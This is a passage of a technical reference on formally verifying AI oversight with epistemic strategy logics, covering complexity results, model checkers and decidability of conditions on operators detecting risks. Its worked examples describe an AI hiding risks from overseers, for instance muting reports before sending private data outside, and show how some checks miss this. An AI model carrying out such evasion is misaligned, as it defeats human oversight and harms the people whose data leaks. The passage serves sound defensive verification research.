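If the starting pair remains unmarked, C2 is true, because even an all-seeing A cannot force a risk that O does not know about. A model with 20 states has 2²⁰ possible sets and so at most 20 × 2²⁰ = 20,971,520 pairs. The actual state always belongs to the set, which rules out half of these. A computer can handle the remaining roughly ten million, but every additional state more than doubles the number.

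Many models need far fewer pairs. The small example has seven states and seven reachable pairs, one for each state. The pair for private data and an external call is blind because its set also contains the state with an internal call. Because A can reach this blind pair in the opening round, the algorithm marks the starting pair in its first pass, and C2 is false. If the report also showed the destination, every set would contain a single state and no pair would be blind.

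C3 needs a second set Y for the states at the end of histories that fit D. Each state is then in neither set, in X alone or in both, which gives at most 20 × 3²⁰ combinations, or about 70 billion. Once Y becomes empty, it stays empty and O relies on X.

### False alarms

If A sees and remembers everything, as in the small example, the check is exact. Otherwise, it may raise a false alarm. Suppose the system log consists of two files and A decides which one records its next call. O must order a file one round in advance and can then read only that file. An all-seeing A knows which file O has ordered and puts an external call with private data in the other, so the algorithm raises an alarm. But if the real A cannot see O's order, it cannot be certain of choosing the unread file, so C2 is true.

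The designer should probably still take this alarm seriously, because A can do damage without being certain, and a guess would succeed in one of the two cases. C1 already allows for lucky guesses by A, but C2, under the usual semantics, counts only what A can guarantee from what it sees. Assuming that A has perfect information partly corrects for this.

C2 can be checked exactly even when A has limited sight. The single-player powerset construction that the previous section applied to O also works for A on the paired model, so C2 is decidable in every finite model. But the construction forms sets of pairs, and with 20 states there could be 2 to the power of 20,971,520 such sets, so the conservative check is the practical one.

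### Keeping the operator informed

C2 only denies A an ability, so it can be true even if O has no strategy for staying informed. If O chooses a file in the two-file example in the same round in which A makes its call, A cannot force O to stay ignorant, because O might open the right file. C2 is therefore true even if A sees everything. But O cannot guarantee that it will know about the call, because it might open the wrong file. O could not tell from an empty file whether A had put the call in the other file or made no external call.

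The simplest version of this stalemate is the shell game in Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici's *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*. A shuffler hides a ball under one of two shells, and a guesser wins by picking the right shell. If the game starts after the shuffler has hidden the ball, the guesser has no uniform strategy that is sure to win. The shuffler cannot prevent a win either, because the guesser may pick the right shell by luck. When players take turns and see everything, either one side can force its goal or the other can prevent it, but this no longer holds once information is hidden or moves are simultaneous.

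A designer who wants O to have a strategy should write ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G(risk → K_O risk). To check it, the algorithm needs only the knowledge sets. O must avoid every set that contains both a state with a risk and a state without one, because the actual state could then have a risk that O does not know about. With 20 states there are 1,048,575 non-empty sets. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) handles a much larger range of requirements on one agent's knowledge over time, also with perfect recall. As with C1, the formula can be vacuously true. If O can stop the work alone, O can prevent every risk by stopping it immediately, which leaves no risk for O to know about.

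If R can help O, the condition becomes ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G(risk → K_O risk). R might, for example, have moves that determine what appears on O's screen. This version is undecidable, which we can prove with a small change to the game from the previous section. We make risk false everywhere in the original game and replace the error state with two new states that O cannot tell apart. Risk is true in one and false in the other, and A chooses between them. O then faces a risk without knowing it exactly when the team has made an error and A has chosen the state where risk is true. So O and R can keep O informed forever if and only if they could have avoided the error state forever in the original game, which no algorithm can decide in general.

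| Condition | What it requires | Checking it with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(risk → K_O risk) | O knows of every risk on every run | polynomial in the number of states |
| ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G(risk → K_O risk) | O has a strategy for staying informed | exponential |
| ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G(risk → K_O risk) | O and R have a joint strategy for keeping O informed | undecidable |
| C2, with an all-seeing A | A cannot force a risk that O does not know about | exponential |

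Each condition in the table implies the one below it, so checking the decidable conditions sometimes settles whether the undecidable one holds. If O has a strategy alone, O and R also have one together. If the check of C2 raises an alarm, O and R have no such strategy, because a uniform strategy that worked against every opponent would also work against an all-seeing A. So even a false alarm for C2 is correct for the stronger condition. In the two-file example with advance orders, such an alarm correctly shows that no strategy of O and R can keep O informed.

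### Knowledge about knowledge

The condition in the first row takes little computation to check because its violation involves only two histories. They have the same length and look the same to O, but only one ends in a risk. An algorithm can extend both histories step by step and store only their two current states, so with 20 states it has at most 400 pairs to search. Checking C2 requires tracking whole sets of states because A does not control the moves of O and R, and so cannot decide in advance which alternative history will still match O's observations at the end.

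Overseers may also need to know what their colleagues know. R might refuse to press until R knows that O knows of the risk, written K_R K_O risk. The general results for such nested formulas look discouraging. Shilov and Garanina report that van der Meyden and Shilov showed model checking for knowledge and linear time to be decidable but nonelementary for two agents with perfect recall, and they prove the same for branching time. Neither result involves strategies. The usual algorithm adds a layer of knowledge sets for each level of nesting, and each layer can be exponentially larger than the one before. Five states give 2⁵ = 32 sets, and a second layer gives 2³², which is more than four billion.

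Cohen and Lomuscio show that nesting alone does not cause this growth. For a language with operators for knowledge and the past, their bound on checking time depends on how often a formula switches between what agents know and what they do not know. If the formula says only that agents know things, the time is polynomial in the number of states, however deep the nesting. "Whenever there is a risk, R knows that O knows it" is such a formula. It fails when there are three histories of equal length such that the first ends in a risk and the third does not, R cannot distinguish the first from the second, and O cannot distinguish the second from the third. With 20 states, the three histories have at most 8,000 combinations of current states. Checking "R knows that O does not know" requires knowledge sets again, and each further switch between knowledge and ignorance can add another exponential.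 A designer can therefore greatly reduce checking time by writing requirements about what agents know rather than what they do not know.

Common knowledge is harder to check. A fact p is common knowledge between O and R, written C_{O,R} p, when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. It fails whenever a finite chain of histories leads from the actual one to one where p is false, and at each step either O or R cannot tell the two histories apart. A chain of two histories can show that one level of knowledge fails, and a chain of three can do so for two levels, but for common knowledge the chain's length has no fixed limit. The undecidability proof uses the same kind of chain to encode the tape, and a single C operator covers chains of every length.

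For two or more agents with perfect recall, Shilov and Garanina find that adding common knowledge to branching-time logic makes model checking undecidable. They report that van der Meyden and Shilov had earlier found the same for linear time. In both settings, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if formulas can refer only to a fixed number of steps ahead and do not contain "until" or "always". So an algorithm can check whether agents have common knowledge at a given time, but there may be no algorithm for checking whether they will ever have it.

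Common knowledge often does not arise at all. Cohen and Lomuscio give an example in which a sender transmits one bit over a channel that delivers it either immediately or one step later. Each further level of "the receiver knows that the sender knows" takes another step to establish. Since there are infinitely many levels, the two never reach common knowledge that the bit has arrived. In the oversight example, O and R never have common knowledge of a risk either. O cannot tell private data with an external call from private data with an internal call. R cannot tell private data with an internal call from public data with an internal call, where there is no risk.

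Making O and R act only on their common knowledge, so that each always knows what the other has done, does not simplify C1. Diaconu and Dima show this in *Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable*. They again encode a Turing machine, but this time one run can hold an entire tape. Some runs represent a configuration of the machine and others a transition. One agent's uncertainty links a configuration to a transition, and the other's links that transition to the next configuration, forming a chain. Each agent has only one action available, so there is no choice of strategy, and the difficulty comes entirely from these chains.

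Such strategies would also be bad for oversight here. A chain connects every working state to every other, so in any round O and R would each have to make the same move whatever their screens showed. They could still prevent harm by both pressing at the first opportunity, but they could no longer stop the work only when there is a risk.

### How nested ability claims erase memory

The first section showed that players without memory can benefit from nested ability operators because each new ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ lets them choose a new strategy. For players with perfect recall, nesting can have the opposite effect. Someone might want to require that A cannot take away the overseers' power to prevent harm:

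¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G ¬harm

In the standard semantics, the inner ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩ starts from the current state alone. O and R may remember everything that happens from then on, but they forget what they observed before.

Bulling and colleagues give a strange example, the full shell game, in which the guesser first sees where the shuffler puts the ball. A guesser who remembers this can always win, so ⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win is true at the start. But ⟨⟨shuffler⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win is also true, because the shuffler only needs to cover the ball, and the inner operator is then evaluated as if the guesser had forgotten where it was. Together, the formulas imply that the guesser can guarantee a win and that the shuffler can take this ability away.

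Their repair evaluates formulas after a history instead of in a state, so an inner strategy can use everything the player has seen. The guesser then keeps the ability to win, and the second formula becomes false. Under the repaired semantics, an agent that can keep p true forever also still has this ability in at least one possible next state. One would expect this of any theory of control, but the standard semantics violates it. Players can still forget their own moves, because histories contain only states. A modeller who wants O to remember pressing the button must include O's last move in the state.

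C2 has the same problem, although it has only one ability operator. Under subjective ability, Bulling and colleagues can write K_a φ as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(φ U φ), which means that φ is true now in every state a considers possible. Knowledge is therefore a special case of ability, and the standard semantics would calculate O's knowledge from the latest report alone. The pairing construction avoids this because X retains the earlier reports.

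The repair does not make model checking decidable in general, because the formula in Dima and Ţiplea's proof has no nested operators and means the same under both semantics. If every coalition has at most one member, model checking is EXPTIME-complete under the standard semantics and k-EXPTIME-complete under the repaired semantics for formulas with up to k nested ability operators. Remembering the past therefore adds another exponential to the worst-case running time for each further level of nesting.

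With objective ability, the two semantics always agree, and the single-agent case stays EXPTIME-complete. Bulling and colleagues suggest that objective ability may be worth using for this reason. But objective ability depends only on the actual history, so ⟨⟨O⟩⟩(φ U φ) no longer means that O knows φ, only that φ is true. If an oversight specification needs to express what O knows, its designer has to add K_O separately and accept the extra complexity.

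### Knowing the other players' strategies

So far, K_O has covered every run of the model, including those in which R presses at random. An operator who knows R's rule can infer more. Suppose O reads "private" and presses, and the work halts. O can tell that R pressed too, but R might have pressed during a harmless internal call. If O knows that R presses only when the log reads "external", O can conclude that there was a risk.

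In *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014), each player chooses a strategy at the start and keeps it, and the strategy is part of the state. The logic treats player i's strategy as an additional agent σ(i), whose information others can pool with their own. The distributed knowledge of O and σ(R) is what O knows from O's observations together with R's strategy.

Adding σ(A) gives what O would know if O also knew the AI's actual policy. The belief operator above instead uses the policy that A's developer has declared. The actual policy always fits the actual run, so what O infers from it is true. Inferences from a declared policy are guaranteed to be true only as long as A complies with it.

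Strategy-dependent knowledge also gives a precise meaning to instructions such as "press if you know that there is a risk". A knowledge-based program is a set of such instructions. It is circular because what people know depends on how everyone acts, which in turn depends on what they know. Huang and van der Meyden therefore call a joint strategy an implementation if it prescribes exactly the actions that the instructions allow when everyone is known to follow that strategy. A program may have several implementations or none.

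In the oversight example, the outcome depends on the instruction. If O and R press only when they know there is a risk, neither ever presses, because neither screen alone is enough to establish it, and A can then cause harm in the second round. If they press unless they know there is no risk, O presses at "private" and R presses at "external", which is the strategy that made C1 true in the first section.

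Huang and van der Meyden prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete when strategies and knowledge depend only on the current observation. They also show that PSPACE is enough to decide whether a knowledge-based program has an implementation, provided the program does not mention common knowledge. Their *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) adds variables for states and strategies, which makes it possible to express that O knows which strategy R is using. Model checking for the most expressive version needs exponential space.

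With perfect recall, requirements on strategy-dependent knowledge can be harder to handle than ability alone. *Synthesis of Distributed Systems from Knowledge-based Specifications* shows that designing strategies to meet knowledge requirements is undecidable even for two agents when one sees everything and the other sees nothing. The blind agent knows a fact at a given time only if it is true at that time on every run that the chosen strategies allow. Changing what the sighted agent does on one run can therefore change what the blind agent knows on all the others. The result refutes part of a conjecture by van der Meyden and Vardi, who expected the problem to be decidable when the agents' information is hierarchical, as it is for plain safety goals. The paper confirms a second part of the conjecture, that the problem is decidable when agents communicate only by simultaneous broadcasts to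 everyone.

### Degrees of uncertainty

K_O risk is an all-or-nothing condition. Suppose that O's screen shows only whether "the data is private" and "the call is external" have the same truth value. When they do, O cannot tell whether there is a risk, but can exclude two of the four working states. With a blank screen, O could exclude none of them, yet C2 is false with either screen.

*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) adds an operator that can express the difference. The operator measures an agent's uncertainty about a chosen set of statements as the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations of truth values the agent considers possible. For the two statements about data and destination, O's uncertainty is 2 bits with the blank screen and 1 bit with the other screen. A designer could require that O's uncertainty never exceed 1 bit. In the paper's example,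 a voter wants to keep a coercer uncertain about two votes. The coercer may be unable to determine either vote but still know that only two of the four combinations are possible. Requiring at least 2 bits of uncertainty rules out this case.

Their operator does not raise the complexity class of model checking, at least for the memoryless strategies they consider. It cannot express anything that K cannot, but it makes some formulas exponentially shorter. Its weakness for oversight is that it ignores likelihood, so a destination that A uses once a year adds as much to O's uncertainty as one A uses every minute.

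Adding probabilities to C3 would fix this. The new condition could be that A cannot force a risk to which O assigns a probability below, say, 1 percent. O would then need probabilities for A's moves, which the declared policy could supply. But the pairing construction would no longer work, because a model with 20 states has a finite number of knowledge sets, while O's probabilities for those states can keep taking new values as observations accumulate.

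Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, study finite systems in which chance alone determines every step, so there are no strategies to find. They show that model checking this logic with perfect recall is still undecidable once formulas can refer to arbitrarily distant times.

Probabilistic automata help to explain why. Such an automaton is a finite machine that reads a sequence of letters and changes state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. By a classical result, no algorithm can decide in general whether some sequence takes the machine to an accepting state with a probability above one half. If the letters are picked at random and O sees them but not the machine's state, then the probability O should assign to an accepting state after each sequence is the probability that the sequence leads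 there. So if the accepting states represent a risk, no algorithm can decide in general whether O could ever have reason to think the risk more likely than not. But for a fixed number of rounds, O has finitely many possible observation sequences, so an algorithm can calculate the probability after each of them.

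## Overseers without memory: decidable but expensive

C1 becomes decidable if O and R have no memory, however different their screens are. A memoryless uniform strategy is a table with one move for each observation. A finite model allows only finitely many such tables, so an algorithm can try them all. The same approach works for every formula of ATL and ATL*. But the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of observations, and no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

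### Guess, prune, check

The standard algorithm goes back to Schobbens. To check ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩γ in a state q, where γ contains no further ability operator, it takes three steps:

1. Guess a uniform memoryless strategy for O and one for R.
2. Prune the model by deleting every transition in which O or R departs from the guessed strategy. All other players keep all their moves.
3. Check whether γ is true on every run from q in the pruned model.

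The third step no longer involves ability, so an ordinary temporal model checker can do it. For ATL, that is a checker for computation tree logic (CTL), one of the older logics that can express only that something holds on all runs or on some run. For C1, the checker only needs to search the pruned model for a path to harm.

In the small example, O's moves matter only at "public" and "private", which gives O four strategies. R also has four, so there are 16 joint strategies. C1 requires O to press at "private" and R to press at "external". Either move is allowed in the other two cases, so four of the 16 work. The stricter formula from the first section also forbids halting the work when there is no risk. This requires O to wait at "public" and R to wait at "internal", so only one joint strategy works. The total stays at 16 however long the work continues, whereas with memory the pair already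 had about 268 million strategies for three rounds.

Most screens show more than two readings. With 10 observations and 3 actions, one overseer has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, and two have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint strategies. A computer that checks a thousand pruned models per second would need 40 days to check all 3.5 billion. With 20 observations each, the pair has about 12 billion billion joint strategies.

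### Denials and nested claims

For a single claim like C1, the problem is in NP, because a nondeterministic machine can guess a strategy and check it in polynomial time. Schobbens showed that the problem is NP-complete. A "no" answer has no such short proof, since it has to rule out every strategy.

Oversight specifications also require checking that no suitable strategy exists. C2 denies that A has an ability, and ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G ¬harm contains one denied ability claim inside another. The algorithm evaluates such formulas from the inside out. For each state, it queries an NP oracle to find out whether a suitable strategy exists, labels the state with the answer, and treats that label as an ordinary proposition when it evaluates the next operator. With 1,000 states and two ability operators, it makes at most 2,000 queries. Given the oracle, the whole procedure runs in polynomial time, so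 model checking for memoryless ATL is in Δ₂ᴾ.

Jamroga and Dix proved in 2006 that the problem is also Δ₂ᴾ-complete, correcting their earlier claim that it was in NP. A typical Δ₂ᴾ problem is a chain of NP questions, each of which depends on the answers to the earlier ones. Nested ability formulas can encode such a chain because negation lets a formula depend on "no" answers as well as "yes" answers.

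Knowledge operators do not make the problem harder. If O has no memory, K_O risk depends only on the current observation, so the algorithm checks for risk in every state that O cannot tell from the current one. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) also lets formulas grant actions to agents or take them away, and the problem is still Δ₂ᴾ-complete.

Their example shows that an agent can learn something from which actions are available. Two robots carry an oxygen tank between a salon, a balcony and the room of a man named Bob. The tank moves only if both go in the same direction, and robot 2 can only go left. Robot 1 cannot tell the salon from the balcony, and robot 2 cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. From the salon, they would have to go right to reach Bob in one step. Allowing robot 2 to go right everywhere does not help, because the robots still don't know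 where they are. Allowing it only in the salon helps if both robots are told about this condition, because both then know when they are in the salon. An overseer would learn of a risk in the same way from a stop button that lights up only when there is one.

For ATL*, the third step of the algorithm needs a checker for linear-time formulas, which can take time exponential in the length of γ but needs only polynomial memory. The algorithm can also try the strategies one after another, reusing the same memory. The whole problem is therefore in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-complete. This is a lower class than 2EXPTIME, the class for ATL* with perfect information and perfect recall, so for ATL* removing the agents' memory lowers the complexity more than hiding information from them raises it.

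### When the model is a program

All these results give complexity relative to the size of a model that lists every state, but model checkers usually receive a program instead. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses the complexity of checking this kind of input. Its input is a set of yes-or-no variables, together with formulas that determine which actions are legal and how the variables change. Each agent observes its own variables and some of those that describe the environment.

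Thirty Boolean variables can describe about a billion states. An overseer who sees 10 of them can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different observations. With 3 actions to choose from at each observation, the overseer has 3¹⁰²⁴ possible strategies, a number with 489 digits. Writing down even one strategy takes time exponential in the number of variables.

The results need three larger complexity classes:

- NEXP contains the problems that a machine solves in exponentially many steps if it may guess and guesses well.
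- P^NEXP contains those that an ordinary machine solves in polynomial time with an oracle for a NEXP problem.
- AEXP(poly) contains those solvable in exponential time by a machine that may alternate between "some guess works" and "every guess works", switching polynomially many times.

The table gives the results for uniform memoryless strategies. Each problem is complete for the class shown, except the one with a range.

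| Logic | Reading | States listed one by one | Compact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic (ATL with X as its only temporal operator) | objective | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition logic | subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL | objective or subjective | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | objective or subjective | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Epistemic strategy logic | not applicable | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

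To show that P^NEXP is enough for ATL, He and colleagues first unfold the program into an explicit model, which takes exponential time. They then evaluate the formula from the inside out as before, with one NP query for each state. Each ability operator may need exponentially many queries, but these can run in parallel, so there are at most as many rounds as ability operators. A known theorem about exponential-time classes puts problems solvable this way in P^NEXP. ATL* is in the same class because translating its temporal formulas into automata also takes exponential time, which the procedure already allows. Checking C1 alone takes only one guess and no nesting, so it is in NEXP.

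The proof that P^NEXP is also necessary treats strategies as Boolean functions. If an agent sees k yes-or-no variables and has two moves, its strategy is a truth table with 2ᵏ rows. The proof starts from a known P^NEXP-complete problem, whose input is a satisfiable logical formula with free variables x₁ to x_w and some unknown Boolean functions. The values of x₁ to x_w in each solution form a binary number, and the problem is to decide whether the largest such number ends in 1. One can determine its bits in order, but each takes a NEXP guess and depends on the bits before it.

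He and colleagues turn this into a game with one stage per bit. At stage i, the team assumes that bit i is 1, claims values for the earlier bits and commits to values for the later ones. A challenger then has two options:

- It can test the team's choice. Other opponents then pick values for the remaining variables, and the team must make the formula true whatever they pick.
- It can dispute an earlier bit j. If the team claimed 1, the game moves to stage j and the team must win from there. If the team claimed 0, the nested formula requires that the team have no winning strategy at stage j.

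A false claim therefore loses in either direction, and the team can win at the last stage exactly when the last bit is 1.

Huang, Chen and Su claimed in 2015 that compact model checking for memoryless ATL and ATL* was NEXP-complete. According to He and colleagues, both halves of that proof fail. The upper-bound argument uses many alternations, so it establishes only AEXP(poly). The lower-bound argument uses a formula about a single step, which can be checked in PSPACE under the objective reading. The second error is easy to confirm, since for a single step from a known state only the moves in that state matter and there is no large table to guess. The new proofs are harder to judge, and He and colleagues acknowledge help with them from GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI language model.

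### Two readings of a single step

Jamroga's robber can open the vault under the objective reading, where a strategy has to work only from the actual state, because one of his two possible entries is the right code. He fails under the subjective reading because neither entry works in both of the situations he cannot tell apart. Control claims usually need the subjective reading, since under the objective one a strategy may exist that nobody knows enough to choose.

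For compact programs, coalition logic is harder to check under the subjective reading than under the objective one, and the small example shows why. Suppose we ask whether O and R can bring about some result in the next step from the risk state. Under the objective reading, only O's move at "private" and R's move at "external" matter, which gives four combinations. Under the subjective reading, the strategy must also work for private data with an internal call, which O cannot rule out, and for public data with an external call, which R cannot rule out. R's move at "internal" and O's move at "public" therefore matter too, which gives 16 combinations. If R's log contained 10 true-or-false variables that O cannot see, a single report to O could match 1,024 different log entries, and the strategy would have to specify R's move for each.

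### Strategies as variables

Epistemic strategy logic (SLK) gives strategies names, so a formula can express that there is a strategy x and that some goal is reached when O follows x. We can then require that O have one strategy that prevents harm together with R and also keeps the work running when R is absent. ATL cannot express this directly, because each ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ introduces its strategies separately.

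This freedom raises the complexity. In ATL, the algorithm can evaluate an inner ability claim once in every state and keep the answers. In SLK, the truth of an inner claim may depend on strategies introduced earlier in the formula, so the answer can differ for each choice of those strategies. The algorithm must alternate repeatedly between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". With compact input, each strategy can be an exponentially large table, which leads to a complexity of AEXP(poly). He and colleagues show that the problem is this hard even for formulas without knowledge operators or "until".

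Unlike ATL, SLK assigns every agent, including the opposing AI, a uniform memoryless strategy before it evaluates a temporal goal. He and colleagues therefore introduce a version with partial binding, in which a formula can fix the strategies of some agents and leave the others free. Model checking for this version is in the same complexity classes as for SLK, for both kinds of input.

### What MCMAS and MCMAS-SLK check

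*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) presents an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems. The user writes a program that lists each agent's local states and actions, specifies which actions the agent may take in each local state, and defines how its state changes. The specification may combine ATL with operators for individual, distributed and common knowledge. MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are often far smaller than a list of the states they represent.

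The tool assumes that agents' actions and knowledge depend on their current local state. A user can build limited memory into that state, as in an extension covered in a later section. But MCMAS does not require uniform strategies by default, so an agent may act differently in two states that look the same to it. Lomuscio and colleagues describe this as a form of guessing. In effect, the default mode checks ability with the algorithm for perfect information, even though it computes knowledge from what each agent observes.

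The default mode's answers therefore mean different things for C1 and C2. If C1 is reported false, O and R have no strategy, because they fail even when they can guess. If it is reported true, that may depend on guesses they cannot rely on. For C2, "true" is the strong result, because it holds even against an AI that always guesses correctly.

MCMAS also has an option for uniform strategies, which derives models in which agents choose the same action whenever their local state is the same. It accepts a formula if at least one of these models satisfies it in every initial state. This fits C1, where one good strategy is enough. Taken literally, though, the definition makes C2 too easy to satisfy, because a single model in which A happens to behave well is enough. It is safer to check whether A can force the bad situation and then negate the result.

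MCMAS-SLK is the version of MCMAS for epistemic strategy logic. Like the uniform option, it searches for uniform memoryless strategies. Imperial College London's page *Extensions for MCMAS* describes MCMAS-SLK as experimental.

In an early experiment, Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga, in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how difficult uniformity makes verification in practice. In their model, workers attack or defend three castles. A worker sees which castles have fallen and whether it can defend its own castle in this round, but not how much damage the others have taken. The experiment tested whether the workers of the first two castles could bring down the third. A team of two workers had about 430 million joint strategies, and a team of five had 3.8 × 10²¹.

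The program SMC treats strategies as the same if they differ only in states that the game never reaches. It builds each strategy by fixing a move only when the game reaches a new state. A faster variant fixes moves along a single path and leaves the rest open. In the smallest model, this left 283 candidate strategies, and the first one it tested worked. Across all five model sizes, it needed at most ten attempts.

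The faster variant is sound but incomplete, so it never reports a strategy that fails but may miss one that works. Pilecki and colleagues used it to check whether two workers could bring down all three castles, and none of the 283 candidates it tested succeeded. The workers cannot in fact do it, but that result alone would not have proved this. The complete variant took 262 seconds on the second-largest model and ran out of time on the largest.

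| Castles model | Standard MCMAS, strategies need not be uniform | SMC, faster variant | Experimental MCMAS, uniform strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.04 s | 0.13 s | 72 s |
| Largest | 2 s | 256 s | timed out |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experimental MCMAS, which used the subjective reading. In the smallest model, it had to check 162 times as many paths as SMC, which used the objective reading. Both programs have also had time to improve since then. But the gap between the first two columns is consistent with the theory, because only the results in the first column were obtained without searching for uniform strategies.

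### What a memoryless check can miss

If a memoryless check confirms C1, then C1 also holds for overseers with memory, as the first section showed. If O and R in the small example start keeping notes, they can ignore the notes and press by the same rule as before.

A negative result does not carry over in this way. This example and the next are original to this reference. Suppose O can stop the work alone. The screen briefly shows whether the next task uses private or public data, then shows the same prompt, "stop or continue?", in both cases. Continuing leads to harm if the data is private but not if it is public. O should prevent harm without ever stopping work on public data. Without memory, O has to give the same answer to every prompt. Always stopping interrupts harmless work, and always continuing leads to harm, so the check reports that O has no suitable strategy. But an operator who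 remembers the screen for one round can stop only the tasks that use private data.

For claims about what the AI cannot do, a good result may be worthless. Suppose A works at a console that always shows "ready". A can mute the reports to O or send private data outside, and sending the data creates a risk. If A sends the data while the reports are on, O's screen shows "external" and O knows of the risk. If A mutes the reports first, O's screen stays blank, just as it does when A has muted the reports and sent nothing. Once A has sent the data, nothing changes.

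Without memory, A must make the same move whenever the console reads "ready". If it always mutes the reports, it never sends the data, and if it always sends the data, the reports reveal its first move. A memoryless check therefore finds that C2 is true. But an AI that remembers one move can mute the reports first and then send the data, leaving O unaware of the risk. If O takes a blank screen to mean that all is well, the same plan makes C3 false.

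Letting A see the whole state in the model easily avoids this particular error. A can then tell whether the reports are muted, and the check finds the plan. For a goal like "reach a risk that O does not know about", with O's knowledge based on the current screen, an agent that sees the whole state gains nothing from memory. So if C2 is true against an A that sees the whole state, it is also true against an A that remembers.

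The result also holds if O has memory, because if O can tell from the current screen alone that there is a risk, remembering earlier screens cannot take that knowledge away. When the states are listed explicitly, this version of the check takes polynomial time, while the exact check in the previous section takes exponential time. But the polynomial-time check may raise a false alarm when O could have worked out the risk from earlier reports.

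Checking even C1 with MCMAS-SLK requires the same care. Suppose that sending the data after muting the reports leads directly to harm and that O and R can do nothing about it. In ATL, C1 is false because A is free to make the two moves in order. The natural translation into SLK says that O and R have strategies that prevent harm against every strategy of A. This formula is true because it covers only A's uniform memoryless strategies, and none of them lets A mute first and send second. Yet any AI that can remember one move could cause the harm. With partial binding, a formula can leave A without an assigned strategy, which gives the same result as ATL.

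## Changing who observes what: hierarchies, public actions and shared observations

A memoryless check can overlook strategies that O and R could follow if they remembered what they saw. A designer can instead change what O and R observe and let them remember all of it. No algorithm decides C1 in general because O and R have incomparable information, which lets a finite game encode a tape of any length. That encoding fails if R also sees O's screen, if everyone sees every action, or if O and R exchange their observations in every round. Each of these arrangements makes C1 decidable, but they place very different demands on the people and the AI.

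### Giving the reviewer the operator's screen

A model has hierarchical observation if its agents can be ranked so that any two states that look the same to one agent also look the same to every agent ranked below it. Copying O's reports to R's screen makes the small example hierarchical. A sees everything, R now sees the report and the log, and O still sees only the report.

An algorithm can handle this because R can predict O. O's rule is in effect an infinite tree that lists a move for every possible sequence of reports. R sees those reports too, so once the two have agreed on the rule, R knows each of O's moves as it happens and can be treated as a single player against the AI. The algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the trees for which R has a winning reply, then tests whether it accepts any tree. If a third overseer sees less than O, the algorithm repeats the step for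 that person's rule.

This settles one question at a time: can a given team reach a given goal? Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, extend such results to whole formulas of ATL*. Their transfer theorem concerns any class of models that meets two conditions. An algorithm must be able to decide, for every team and every ω-regular goal, whether the team can enforce the goal against everyone else. (A goal is ω-regular if a finite automaton reading the infinite run can recognise it, which covers everything that ATL*'s temporal operators can express.) The class must also contain, along with each model, the same model started from any state the game can reach. Model checking for ATL* is then decidable on the whole class, by a simple procedure:

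1. Take an innermost claim ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, so that γ contains only temporal operators.
2. For each reachable state, hand the moves of everyone outside A to "Nature" and solve the game that starts there.
3. Mark the states where A wins with a new proposition, and put this proposition in place of the claim.
4. Repeat until no ability operator remains.

Removing players and moving the start both preserve hierarchical observation, because neither changes what the remaining players see. For C1, the procedure stops after one pass, and only O and R need to be ranked, because Nature chooses A's moves.

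The marks in step 3 can depend on the state alone because, in this semantics, the truth of an inner claim does not depend on anything the players observed before. The theorem therefore has the same odd consequence as the full shell game, where a guesser who has seen the ball loses the ability to find it.

The logic has no knowledge operators either, but for the requirement ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G(risk → K_O risk) we can add the necessary knowledge by pairing each state with O's knowledge set, as in the check of C2. (This derivation is original to this reference.) R sees everything O sees, so R can also work out this set. Showing it to both therefore tells neither of them anything new and preserves the ranking. The requirement becomes the ordinary safety goal of avoiding every pair where there is a risk and O does not know it. The condition is therefore decidable once R can see both screens, although it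 was undecidable for two separate screens.

### Rankings that change or lapse

R's current view does not always have to include O's. Suppose O's screen shows what R's log showed in the previous round. R can then tell what O sees by remembering the previous log entry, even though the latest entry does not reveal it. Berthon and colleagues therefore also compare information sets, the sets of histories that an agent considers possible after everything it has seen.

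| Condition | When the ranking must hold | What is decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical observation | always, by current views | all of ATL* |
| Static hierarchical information | always, by information sets, in a fixed order | all of ATL* |
| Dynamic hierarchical information | always, by information sets, but the order may change | all of ATL* |
| Recurring hierarchical information | infinitely often on every run | a single goal, if every player can tell whether a run achieves it |

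A change of shift can satisfy the dynamic condition. R may start out better informed and O may become better informed later, if R gives O its complete log at the handover. A partial summary would not be enough, because each would then know something the other did not.

The recurring condition suits a reviewer who does not watch O's screen all the time. If R receives all of O's reports so far in every tenth round, including that round's report, the ranking holds in those rounds. C1 then qualifies in the small example, since both overseers recognise the state of harm. Berthon and colleagues point out that nested claims do not qualify in general. The new propositions in step 3 mark facts that some players may be unable to observe, and the known algorithm requires goals that the players can observe.

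### What each further level costs

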